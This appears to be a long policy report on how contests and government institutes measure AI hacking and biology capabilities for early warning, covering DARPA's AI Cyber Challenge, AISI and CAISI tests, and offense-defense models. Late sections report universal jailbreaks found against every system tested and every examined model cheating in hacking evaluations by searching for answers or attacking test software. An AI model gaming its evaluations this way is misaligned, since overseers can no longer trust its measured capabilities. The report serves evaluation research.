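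The corrected announcement contains another error. At one point it describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities the systems identified, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the vulnerabilities they identified, up from 68% in the semifinal.

Some of the increase from 37% to 86% in a year surely came from better systems, but the organisers also changed the test. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself, and it ran in a tightly restricted environment. Finalists could submit patches without a proof and manage their own cloud computers. However, the final total combined the findings of only seven systems, compared with nearly 40 in the semifinal, which makes the improvement more impressive.

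Both totals also exceed what any one system achieved. The second-place company, Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 43 proofs accepted and about 31 patches. Someone who downloaded one of these systems should expect results closer to these than to the totals of 54 and 43.

DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define a task as any successful proof, patch, report check or linked finding. Infosecurity Magazine reported the figure as $152 "per fix", though a patch is only one kind of task. Total spending in the slides was $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. At $152 each, that implies about 2,360 successes, far more than 63 flaws could supply unless many were repeats. One system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the spending by distinct planted flaws gives about $6,600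 for each one found, or $8,300 for each one patched. These figures exclude the millions of dollars spent building the systems. They may still compare well with the cost of human experts, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars per reported flaw. But an estimate of what a similar search would cost an attacker should start from thousands of dollars per flaw.

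### How many real flaws did the systems find?

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, but published counts differ. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten pieces of software. Woeste reports 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which later handled the reports to the software's maintainers.

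None of the three accounts explains why the numbers differ, but timing and definitions are probably responsible for most of the differences. DARPA published its number on the day it announced the winners, and noted in its slides that more information would follow once the maintainers had been told. Woeste's 27 are candidates that a security company, Ada Logics, reproduced over several rounds of testing. Some of them did not matter for security. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so they do not treat an exception as a vulnerability. In other cases, the maintainers had fixed the problem before anyone reported it. More than half of the 25 flaws listed by Zhang and colleagues are in POI and a similar program for PDF files, and in many of those cases the program runs out of memory.

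A count of real flaws therefore depends on who decides what is a flaw, which is a good reason for organisers to plant some. But even the lowest count shows that the systems can find vulnerabilities in software people were using, which planted flaws cannot show. Each of the seven systems found at least one.

### Why the best system won

Team Atlanta's system scored almost twice as high as its nearest rival, but Zhang and colleagues found that most of its lead came from continuing to run.

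| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Share of patches accepted | Spending | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 84% | $103,300 | Failed on every POI challenge |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 79% | $39,600 | No activity after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 32% | $31,800 | No activity after the fourth phase |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 23% | $75,400 | Bursts of invalid patches |
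| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 100% | $57,800 | A configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 75% | $39,800 | A fault in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 33% | $7,800 | Ran out of computing resources and crashed |

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems stopped, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring for the rest of the contest. Team Atlanta said its greatest challenge was balancing new ideas with stability. Kim recalled that the team found a serious fault six hours before the submission deadline and woke everyone at five in the morning to fix it.

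Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because it lost fewer points for wrong submissions. Theori had 227 points before penalties and Trail of Bits had 220, but Theori lost 16.3 and Trail of Bits only 0.6.

The Java challenges allow a fairer comparison of skill because the organisers released nearly all of them in the first two phases, when most systems were still working. Theori scored highest on these challenges for proving that flaws existed, with 31.6 points to Team Atlanta's 27.0, but Team Atlanta was still the best at patching them.

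This ranking is fair for software maintainers, who have little use for a tool that crashes on the third day, but it is a misleading guide to danger. The rules prohibited human intervention, so a system that stopped in phase three stayed stopped, whereas a criminal with the same system could restart it. Carney similarly said that the scoreboard accurately reflected performance in the contest but not the systems' potential, or even their ability at the time.

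### What did AI add?

A high score may not be due to AI, since Mayhem was already finding flaws by fuzzing nine years earlier. To see how many flaws could be found without AI, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzing program on all 63 planted flaws. It found 34 in three runs of up to six hours.

The fuzzing program had an advantage over the competitors because the researchers ran it only on the harnesses that led to a planted flaw. The contest systems had to divide their computing power among as many as 50 harnesses per challenge, most of which did not lead to one. Even so, more than half of the planted flaws could be found without a language model. The organisers had deliberately made many of the later C challenges easy to solve by fuzzing, to test whether systems could patch flaws and recognise duplicates. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only such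 basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzing program missed. Both found another 32, the fuzzing program alone found two, and neither found the remaining seven. The 22 are the best available measure of what AI contributed, because nearly all the systems included fuzzing and most added language models to it. Fuzzing Brain's system, which used only basic fuzzing and language models, still found several of the 22.

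Reading the code helped find some of these flaws because they could be reached only through input in a particular format. One required a valid spreadsheet file, and others required text that the program first decoded or decompressed. Random changes to an input almost never produce such formats, but a language model can work out the format from the code and write a suitable input. The advantage was greatest in Java, where fuzzing alone found 4 of 23 flaws and the systems found 14 more. The advantage also depended heavily on the systems being told where to look, since 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges about a recent change.

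An official who saw only that AI systems had found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, might conclude that a dangerous new ability had appeared. But the older method could not find 22 of the flaws, about a third. That figure is more relevant to early warning, though whether it would justify an alarm is debatable, and nobody could have calculated it from the scoreboard. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers of future contests enter simple baseline systems of their own alongside the teams.

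### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues did something similar for patching. They gave two simple AI agents, both using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working proof of each planted flaw and the resulting crash report. The agents wrote patches, and a program checked that the software could still be built, that the proof no longer worked and that the usual tests passed. Two people independently read every patch that passed these checks.

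Reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches from one agent (38%) and 26 of the 57 from the other (46%). Many of the bad patches hid the symptom without removing the cause. For example, an agent might respond to an infinite loop by making the program stop after a fixed number of rounds. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges, and another introduced a memory leak. The agents' use of the language model cost about $340 in total, and checking their work by hand took two person-weeks.

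The contest systems generally did better by the contest's own standard, as the table of teams shows, but that standard relied mostly on automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues want future contests to also assess whether a patch is right in substance. A careful maintainer might therefore reject the patches for some of the 43 patched flaws.

The count of 54 flaws found is much more reliable, because an input either crashes the program or does not. This kind of contest therefore gives better evidence about finding flaws than about fixing them, although DARPA mainly wanted to improve fixing.

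### What a contest can warn about

The result of the AI Cyber Challenge is best read as a lower bound on what automatic systems could do in August 2025. Using models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, seven systems could find at least 54 of the competition's 63 flaws for under $360,000. They did so under public rules, so disputes about methods can't overturn the result.

It is unclear how much more the teams' systems could have done, because several stopped working long before the end. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their credits for language models, and Trail of Bits chose not to use the most expensive reasoning models. Several teams have since done better outside the contest. According to Woeste, Fuzzing Brain's system later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 pieces of software, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them. Team Atlanta found 25 more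 in 16 other pieces of software.

For this reason, a contest can provide evidence that AI systems have a dangerous capability, but not that they lack it. If the seven systems had found only five flaws, the cause might have been weak AI, or it might have been full disks and badly configured software, which did stop some systems from finding easy flaws. Zhang and colleagues often could not tell why a system had missed a particular flaw, because the teams chose which logs to upload and the organisers had designed the logging for scoring and live monitoring.

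The lower bound also applies only to the tasks that the organisers chose, which did not include attacks. A proof of vulnerability shows that an input can crash a program. An attacker usually wants to take control of the computer or steal data, which can require much more work, and the contest gave no points for that. The Cyber Grand Challenge rewarded working exploits, but for programs that nobody used. So neither contest measured whether AI could break into real systems, which is what the hospitals with 491-day patching times would most need to know. The results are even less informative about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

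The slow pace of contests is another weakness. DARPA's took two years from announcement to final, with a semifinal halfway through. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 to 8 months, as AISI has estimated, it doubles 1.5 to 2.5 times between annual contests. An agency could run smaller contests more often, but it would need comparable tasks each time. DARPA promised to publish its challenges and data, which helps researchers but makes it risky to reuse the same flaws, since newer models may have learned the answers.

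A contest built for warning would look rather different from this one. Zhang and colleagues make two other suggestions that would help, although they make them for reasons other than warning. The first is a separate competition for systems that use open models, which would show what anyone can do with a model that nobody can withdraw. Only one finalist in this contest used an open model. The second is a format in which systems attack each other's patches, as they did in 2016. An agency could also keep a stock of secret flaws to reuse every few months, and set a threshold for raising the alarm.

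### Newer contests

Most of the contests the US government has started or considered since then are meant to produce useful technology. DARPA and ARPA-H followed the AI Cyber Challenge with $1.4 million in prizes for finalists who get their systems into software that critical infrastructure depends on. Each prize is $10,000, and a team can win up to $200,000. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (formerly DIUx), which released the xView images that Clark praised, offered up to $100 million for a system that lets a commander direct large numbers of autonomous vehicles by voice or text. One official said it would directly affect their "lethality" (Jamison, 2026, *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*). A contest like this creates a military capability, and any information it provides about risk is a by-product.

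ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* describes a Department of Homeland Security competition for algorithms that pick out dangerous organisms from the mixture of genetic material in an environmental sample. It offers up to $999,990 in total, and entrants had until 14 October 2026 to submit proposals. The last of its three stages is a blinded validation, which should make it hard for teams to tune their algorithms to the test. The competition could improve early warning of an outbreak, but it does not measure whether AI helps anyone cause one.

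The proposal closest to what Clark described in 2018 is in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, the Action Plan recommends that federal agencies hold an "AI hackathon" in which many outsiders test AI systems for vulnerabilities. Participants would be testing the AI systems rather than using them as tools, so the event could reveal weaknesses that neither the developers nor the government had thought to look for. But hackathons are usually short and participants choose how to attack the systems, so finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety, and two events would be difficult to compare.

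Prizes could also improve the tools governments use to monitor AI. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed competitions in AI verification, along with shared hardware for testing the technology and a data centre built to be fully verifiable. CAISI would lead the competitions and philanthropists would fund them. If the competitions succeeded, governments might be able to check what AI developers tell them about their work. Clark said in September that no third party could do this. Verification seems a better use of a prize than another general contest in finding flaws, because the organisers would know exactly what they wanted and a faster result would carry less risk of misuse.

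Private organisations can run contests for much less money. In April 2026 the SANS Institute, a security training company, opened a two-month competition for AI agents that investigate computer break-ins (SANS Institute, *Two Words That Changed Cybersecurity*, 2026). It offered just over $22,000 in prizes, and more than 1,100 people had registered by the day it opened. The judges were to score accuracy and how well each agent dealt with its own false claims, because the prototype SANS gave entrants still made things up more often than its developers wanted.

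## How do government institutes test models for dangerous abilities?

A government can also test AI systems without holding a contest. NIST does this for face recognition, where products do much the same job and can all be tested on one set of images. According to Whittlestone and Clark, NIST's 2019 study of more than a hundred systems found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, and came with 1,200 pages of technical analysis of particular systems' problems. NIST's work also helped outsiders run their own tests, including the earlier Gender Shades study, which built on a dataset and methods from the agency.

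General-purpose models are harder to test because the same model can write a poem, repair a program or explain how to grow a virus. Testers have to decide which abilities to look for, and they need better access to the models. The 2021 proposal required only the access an ordinary customer would have. Government institutes now test models before they are released, sometimes without the safeguards that customers' versions would have.

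AISI has tested models since November 2023 and had covered more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. After a test with open internet access went wrong in July 2026, AISI explained that it gives models this access in some tests because a human attacker would have it.

In the United States, CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, its partners since 2024, had renegotiated their agreements. This meant all five leading American developers took part, but participation was voluntary and CAISI had no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,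 including some of models that are still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

Testers have two good reasons to remove a model's safeguards. First, a model that refuses to answer looks the same in the results as one that doesn't know the answer. Second, attackers can often get past safeguards, so a test without them shows what a determined attacker might get from the model. AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and over seven hours to break another released six months later.

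### Questions and written instructions

The simplest test is a set of questions. AISI wrote two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025, the best models exceeded the experts' biology score by about 60%, which implies a score of roughly 61%.

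Question sets are easy to repeat, so they're useful for tracking progress, but they become less useful once models score near the top. GPQA-Diamond is a public set of difficult science questions. CAISI gave it to four models in spring 2026, and all scored between 87% and 96%. The same four ranged from 32% to 71% on a set of hacking tasks, a difference that an official looking only at the science scores would have missed.

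AISI also tests whether a model can guide someone through a whole experiment, which a correct answer alone doesn't show. It asks models to write full laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions. An AI judge scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and laboratory checks confirmed that selected ones worked. The AI judge makes the test faster but adds a source of error, and AISI says checking its automatic graders remains a significant part of its work.

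Governments have published fewer results for chemistry. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Hacking puzzles

The standard test for computer security skills is *capture the flag*. The tester hides a short string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to reach it. Grading is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

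AISI has 96 such tasks and uses 70 of them to compare models over time: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years of experience. In late 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. Two years later, the best solved half. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. The choice of tasks can't explain an increase this large. Small differences between models on expert tasks mean much less, because each of the eight in the comparison set is worth 12.5 percentage points.

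The score also depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model needs a program around it that lets it run commands and keep track of its progress. AISI spent two weeks improving this program and its instructions, which raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version could also match an ordinary version's 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget. An institute that skipped this work might underestimate what attackers could do with the same model.

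Capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, and their format reveals that there is a weakness to find. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that several groups have moved towards more realistic tests because fixed puzzles no longer show how the best models behave. It quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years" are saturated within months.

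### Simulated networks

A real break-in can take dozens of steps, and a failure at any of them may stop the attacker. AISI tests whether models can carry out such an attack on a *cyber range*, an isolated imitation of a computer network. Its main range, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the system to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

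| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested first | 22 | 3 |
| Most capable American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

AISI published the first Mythos result in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, and was the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI). Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so test results can go out of date before a developer's next launch.

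Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could easily have a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be chance. The average number of steps completed is more informative because even failed attempts add to it. It shows a clear progression from Opus 4.6 to the best models of July.

AISI cautions that completing the range is limited evidence of what a model could do in a real attack, because the model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and isn't penalised for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own after gaining access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it planned new ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks.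 Many of the slow-patching hospitals probably have some defences, so their risk lies somewhere between these two cases.

### The length of task a model can finish

Success rates on different tests are hard to combine into a trend, so AISI also measures a *time horizon*. The length of each capture-the-flag task is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI uses estimates for the rest. AISI then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

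AISI estimated doubling times of 8 months, and later 4.7 months, by fitting a curve to the time horizons of the best models over time. The later estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving one out gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Figures from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks.

AISI's tests measure the newest models much less precisely because they include few long tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The tests can show that these models exceeded the trend, but not by how much.

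Computing budgets affect the results even more. To compare old and new models, AISI normally stops each model after it has processed 2.5 million tokens, which are small pieces of text. This limit cuts off long tasks first, because they need the most computing. With 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Newer models benefit more from a larger budget, which makes the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper.

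A government that uses time horizons as a threshold would therefore also have to specify the budget. For the 20-hour intrusion considered earlier, a doubling time of 4.7 months put the threshold at 5 to 6 hours. A model with a horizon of 2 hours on the small budget and 14 hours on the large one would be well below or far above that threshold, depending on which budget was used. If the larger budget shortened the doubling time in proportion, to about 2.9 months, the threshold would have to drop to between 2 and 3 hours.

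### People with and without AI

Making a biological weapon requires a person to do physical work in a laboratory, so testers run *uplift studies*, which compare people who have access to AI with people who don't.

On written tasks, AI helps beginners a lot. AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people could do it with the internet alone, that would mean 54% could do it with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives a similar result for questions and coding tasks done on a computer. AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer. On a test of practical virology, the average score rose from 5% to 28%.

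The effect in a real laboratory was much smaller. In summer 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It wasn't a government study. Its funders, which included an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had no authority over the design.

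The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. All participants had the same equipment and no teacher, and they had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a modified virus that made cells glow green. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

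| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the whole sequence. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. But so few people in either group finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

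The partial results look better for AI. People who used it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished the cell task about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. Even so, the main result does not show that AI had no effect.

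The models were least helpful where a task required exact details. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI more did no better on the cell task. AISI, by contrast, reports that beginners in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at difficult laboratory work, but it gives no figures.

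For an official in 2026, the trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make many beginners competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about newer models or people with some training. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

### Chinese and American models

Many of CAISI's published evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones, as the AI Action Plan directs. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 sets of tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that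 Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

By May 2026, when it published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI had a way to turn such results into a delay in months. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

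1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI then looks for the date when American models reached a similar score to DeepSeek's.

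The delay depends heavily on who chooses the tests:

| Source of the comparison | Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro's delay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Tests that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 capture-the-flag tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | At least 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine sets of tests in five fields | About 8 months |

CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public. But the estimate gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so AISI's figures are more relevant for a warning about cyberattacks, though its range results come from a few simulated networks.

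A ranking can also distract from the danger. On 23 July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, which mainly found that it performed significantly below the best American models. When tested on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and CAISI (2026) concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access. AISI had said almost the same about Mythos Preview about three months earlier, in April. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, and the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting the attacks.

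### How institutes compare with contests

Institutes work much faster than competitions. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, whereas DARPA's second contest took two years. But people still have to check the results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined for cheating in hacking tests tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. Staff read the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results to make sure cheating hasn't inflated them, which slows the work.

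Running a test is also much cheaper than running a contest. One attempt at a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 (AISI), so ten cost about $850, excluding the salaries of the people who build the ranges and read the transcripts. By comparison, running the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge final cost $359,000, and the seven finalists' semifinal prizes totaled $14 million. Trials with people are far more expensive than tests of a model alone. Active Site's 153 participants could each attend 39 four-hour sessions, or almost 24,000 hours in total.

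Contests are better than institute tests at trying out different ideas. Seven teams spent a year on their systems for DARPA's final, and together they found more flaws than any one team did. An institute usually runs every model with the same simple program and a fixed budget, which makes comparisons fair but probably understates what an inventive attacker could do. To bring in outsiders, AISI announced a bounty in November 2024 for new tests and better programs to run models with (AISI). It has also used results from a public contest in attacking AI agents, which showed that more capable models were hardly better at resisting attacks.

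Secrecy helps institutes keep their tests useful, since models can't learn the answers. AISI doesn't publish the details of its most dangerous tasks. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, grades models on data that nobody else has. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the work, which makes these tests much harder to trust than a contest with public rules and scores. NIST announced CAISI's more than 40 evaluations without listing them or giving their results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House said in August it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document or its metrics.

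The institutes' greatest advantage is access to unreleased models. The finalists in DARPA's contest used models that were already on sale, so attackers would also have had access to any dangerous ability the contest revealed. Testing a model before release can add weeks or months of warning, but this requires the company's cooperation. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after its release, and the way Moonshot hosted it limited them to a small selection of tests. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on computers it rented, but only because DeepSeek had already made the model available to everyone.

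## Can tests show whether AI favours attackers or defenders?

Most of the tests described so far score only attack or only defence. AISI and CAISI measure how well models attack, while the AI Cyber Challenge gave points for finding and patching flaws but none for attacks. Since 2025 several research teams have scored both attack and defence on the same software. Their results conflict, partly because people use "the balance" to mean three things: how often AI succeeds at attack and defence tasks, what those tasks cost, and how much harm results once both sides have adapted.

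If a model can write working exploits for 60 of 100 flaws and sound patches for 80, defence is ahead on task success. But attackers may still be ahead on cost if testing and installing a patch costs ten times as much as running an exploit. Neither comparison measures the number of break-ins, which also depends on how many owners install the patches and whether attackers switch to another method, such as stolen passwords.

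*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists further meanings of the balance, including the incentive to attack at all and the extent of the damage. It suggests that asking which side the balance favours is not very useful, since the goal is to shift it towards defence either way. But a government that can influence who gets a new model first still needs to know whether the model would help attackers or defenders more.

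### Why the balance can reverse

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance can change direction as both sides invest more. They start with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The ease of attack is then

R = D ÷ (the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success).

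For example, a company spends $1 million on security, and an attacker needs $3 million for an even chance of breaking in, so R is 1/3. The company then doubles its spending. If the attacker now needs $8 million, R falls to 1/4 and the balance has moved towards defence. If the attacker needs only $4 million, R rises to 1/2 and the balance has moved towards attack, even though a break-in has become more expensive.

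Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While investment is low, the attacker uses extra resources to reach places the defender has not covered. Beyond a certain level, the defender leaves few gaps. Half a border wall achieves little because an invader can go around it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in large part because of the cost, and Germany planned its Second World War invasion to exploit the gap.

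AI increases the number of software flaws each side can find, which has much the same effect as both sides investing more. The same technology could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

The theory does not predict when the change would come, or whether it has already happened. It also does not apply everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the necessary conditions probably do not hold for missile defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. An organisation that spends nothing while attackers spend more becomes easier to attack.

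### An illustration with 100 flaws

A much simpler calculation produces the same reversal and shows what could prevent it. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each search it independently, and each side finds a share *p* of the flaws. If defenders fix everything they find, the number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

100 × p × (1 − p).

If attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of 100 flaws, attackers have 9 they can use. At 50% they have 25, and at 90% they have 9 again, because defenders have already fixed most of the flaws attackers find.

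Now suppose that a share *u* of the flaws defenders find stays unpatched. The number becomes

100 × p × (1 − (1 − u) × p).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | If 30% stay unpatched | If 50% stay unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 50 |

Better search by both sides helps defenders only if they can also patch most of the flaws they find. If they leave 30% of those flaws unpatched, raising the share that each side finds from 50% to 90% does not help them. If they leave half or more unpatched, the number of flaws attackers can use never falls, however good the search becomes.

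The order in which the two sides get a new tool also matters a great deal. If defenders find 90 of 100 flaws but leave 30% of those unpatched, attackers who find 50 of the 100 have about 19 they can use. If defenders find 50 and attackers find 90, with the same share unpatched, attackers have about 59. This is the argument for giving defenders a new model first.

Among other simplifications, the calculation treats all flaws as equally useful and the two sides' searches as independent. In practice, attackers and defenders who use the same model will often find the same flaws, which helps defenders who patch quickly. If both sides found exactly the same 90% of flaws and defenders left 30% of those unpatched, attackers would have 27 usable flaws instead of 33.

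### Experiments that score both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. The matches took place on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests, and lasted 15 minutes each. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team used one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had the administrator's password for its machine, while the attacker knew only its target's address.

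Defenders had a significantly higher success rate than attackers only when patching a flaw was enough to count as success. They patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%), while attackers got into 13 of 46 machines (28.3%; p = 0.019). But many defenders damaged the services they were supposed to protect, for example by changing remote login settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. Only 11 of 46 (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept everything running throughout, and only seven (15.2%) did both and also kept the attacker out. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' success rate (p = 0.81 and p = 0.21, respectively).

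Forty-six cases are too few to establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues describe. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the break-in rate and the rate of patching with services intact runs from 14 percentage points in favour of defence to 22 in favour of attack. The strictest measure also disadvantages defenders. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven defenders were credited with a complete defence, because a defender who had patched nothing could not count as successful. More than half of the matches were draws, most often because neither side achieved much.

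There are other reasons for caution. The short matches probably hurt attackers more, since a full attack takes several steps. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, and some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran them. Still, the experiment is useful because it shows how easily the definition of a successful defence can change the result.

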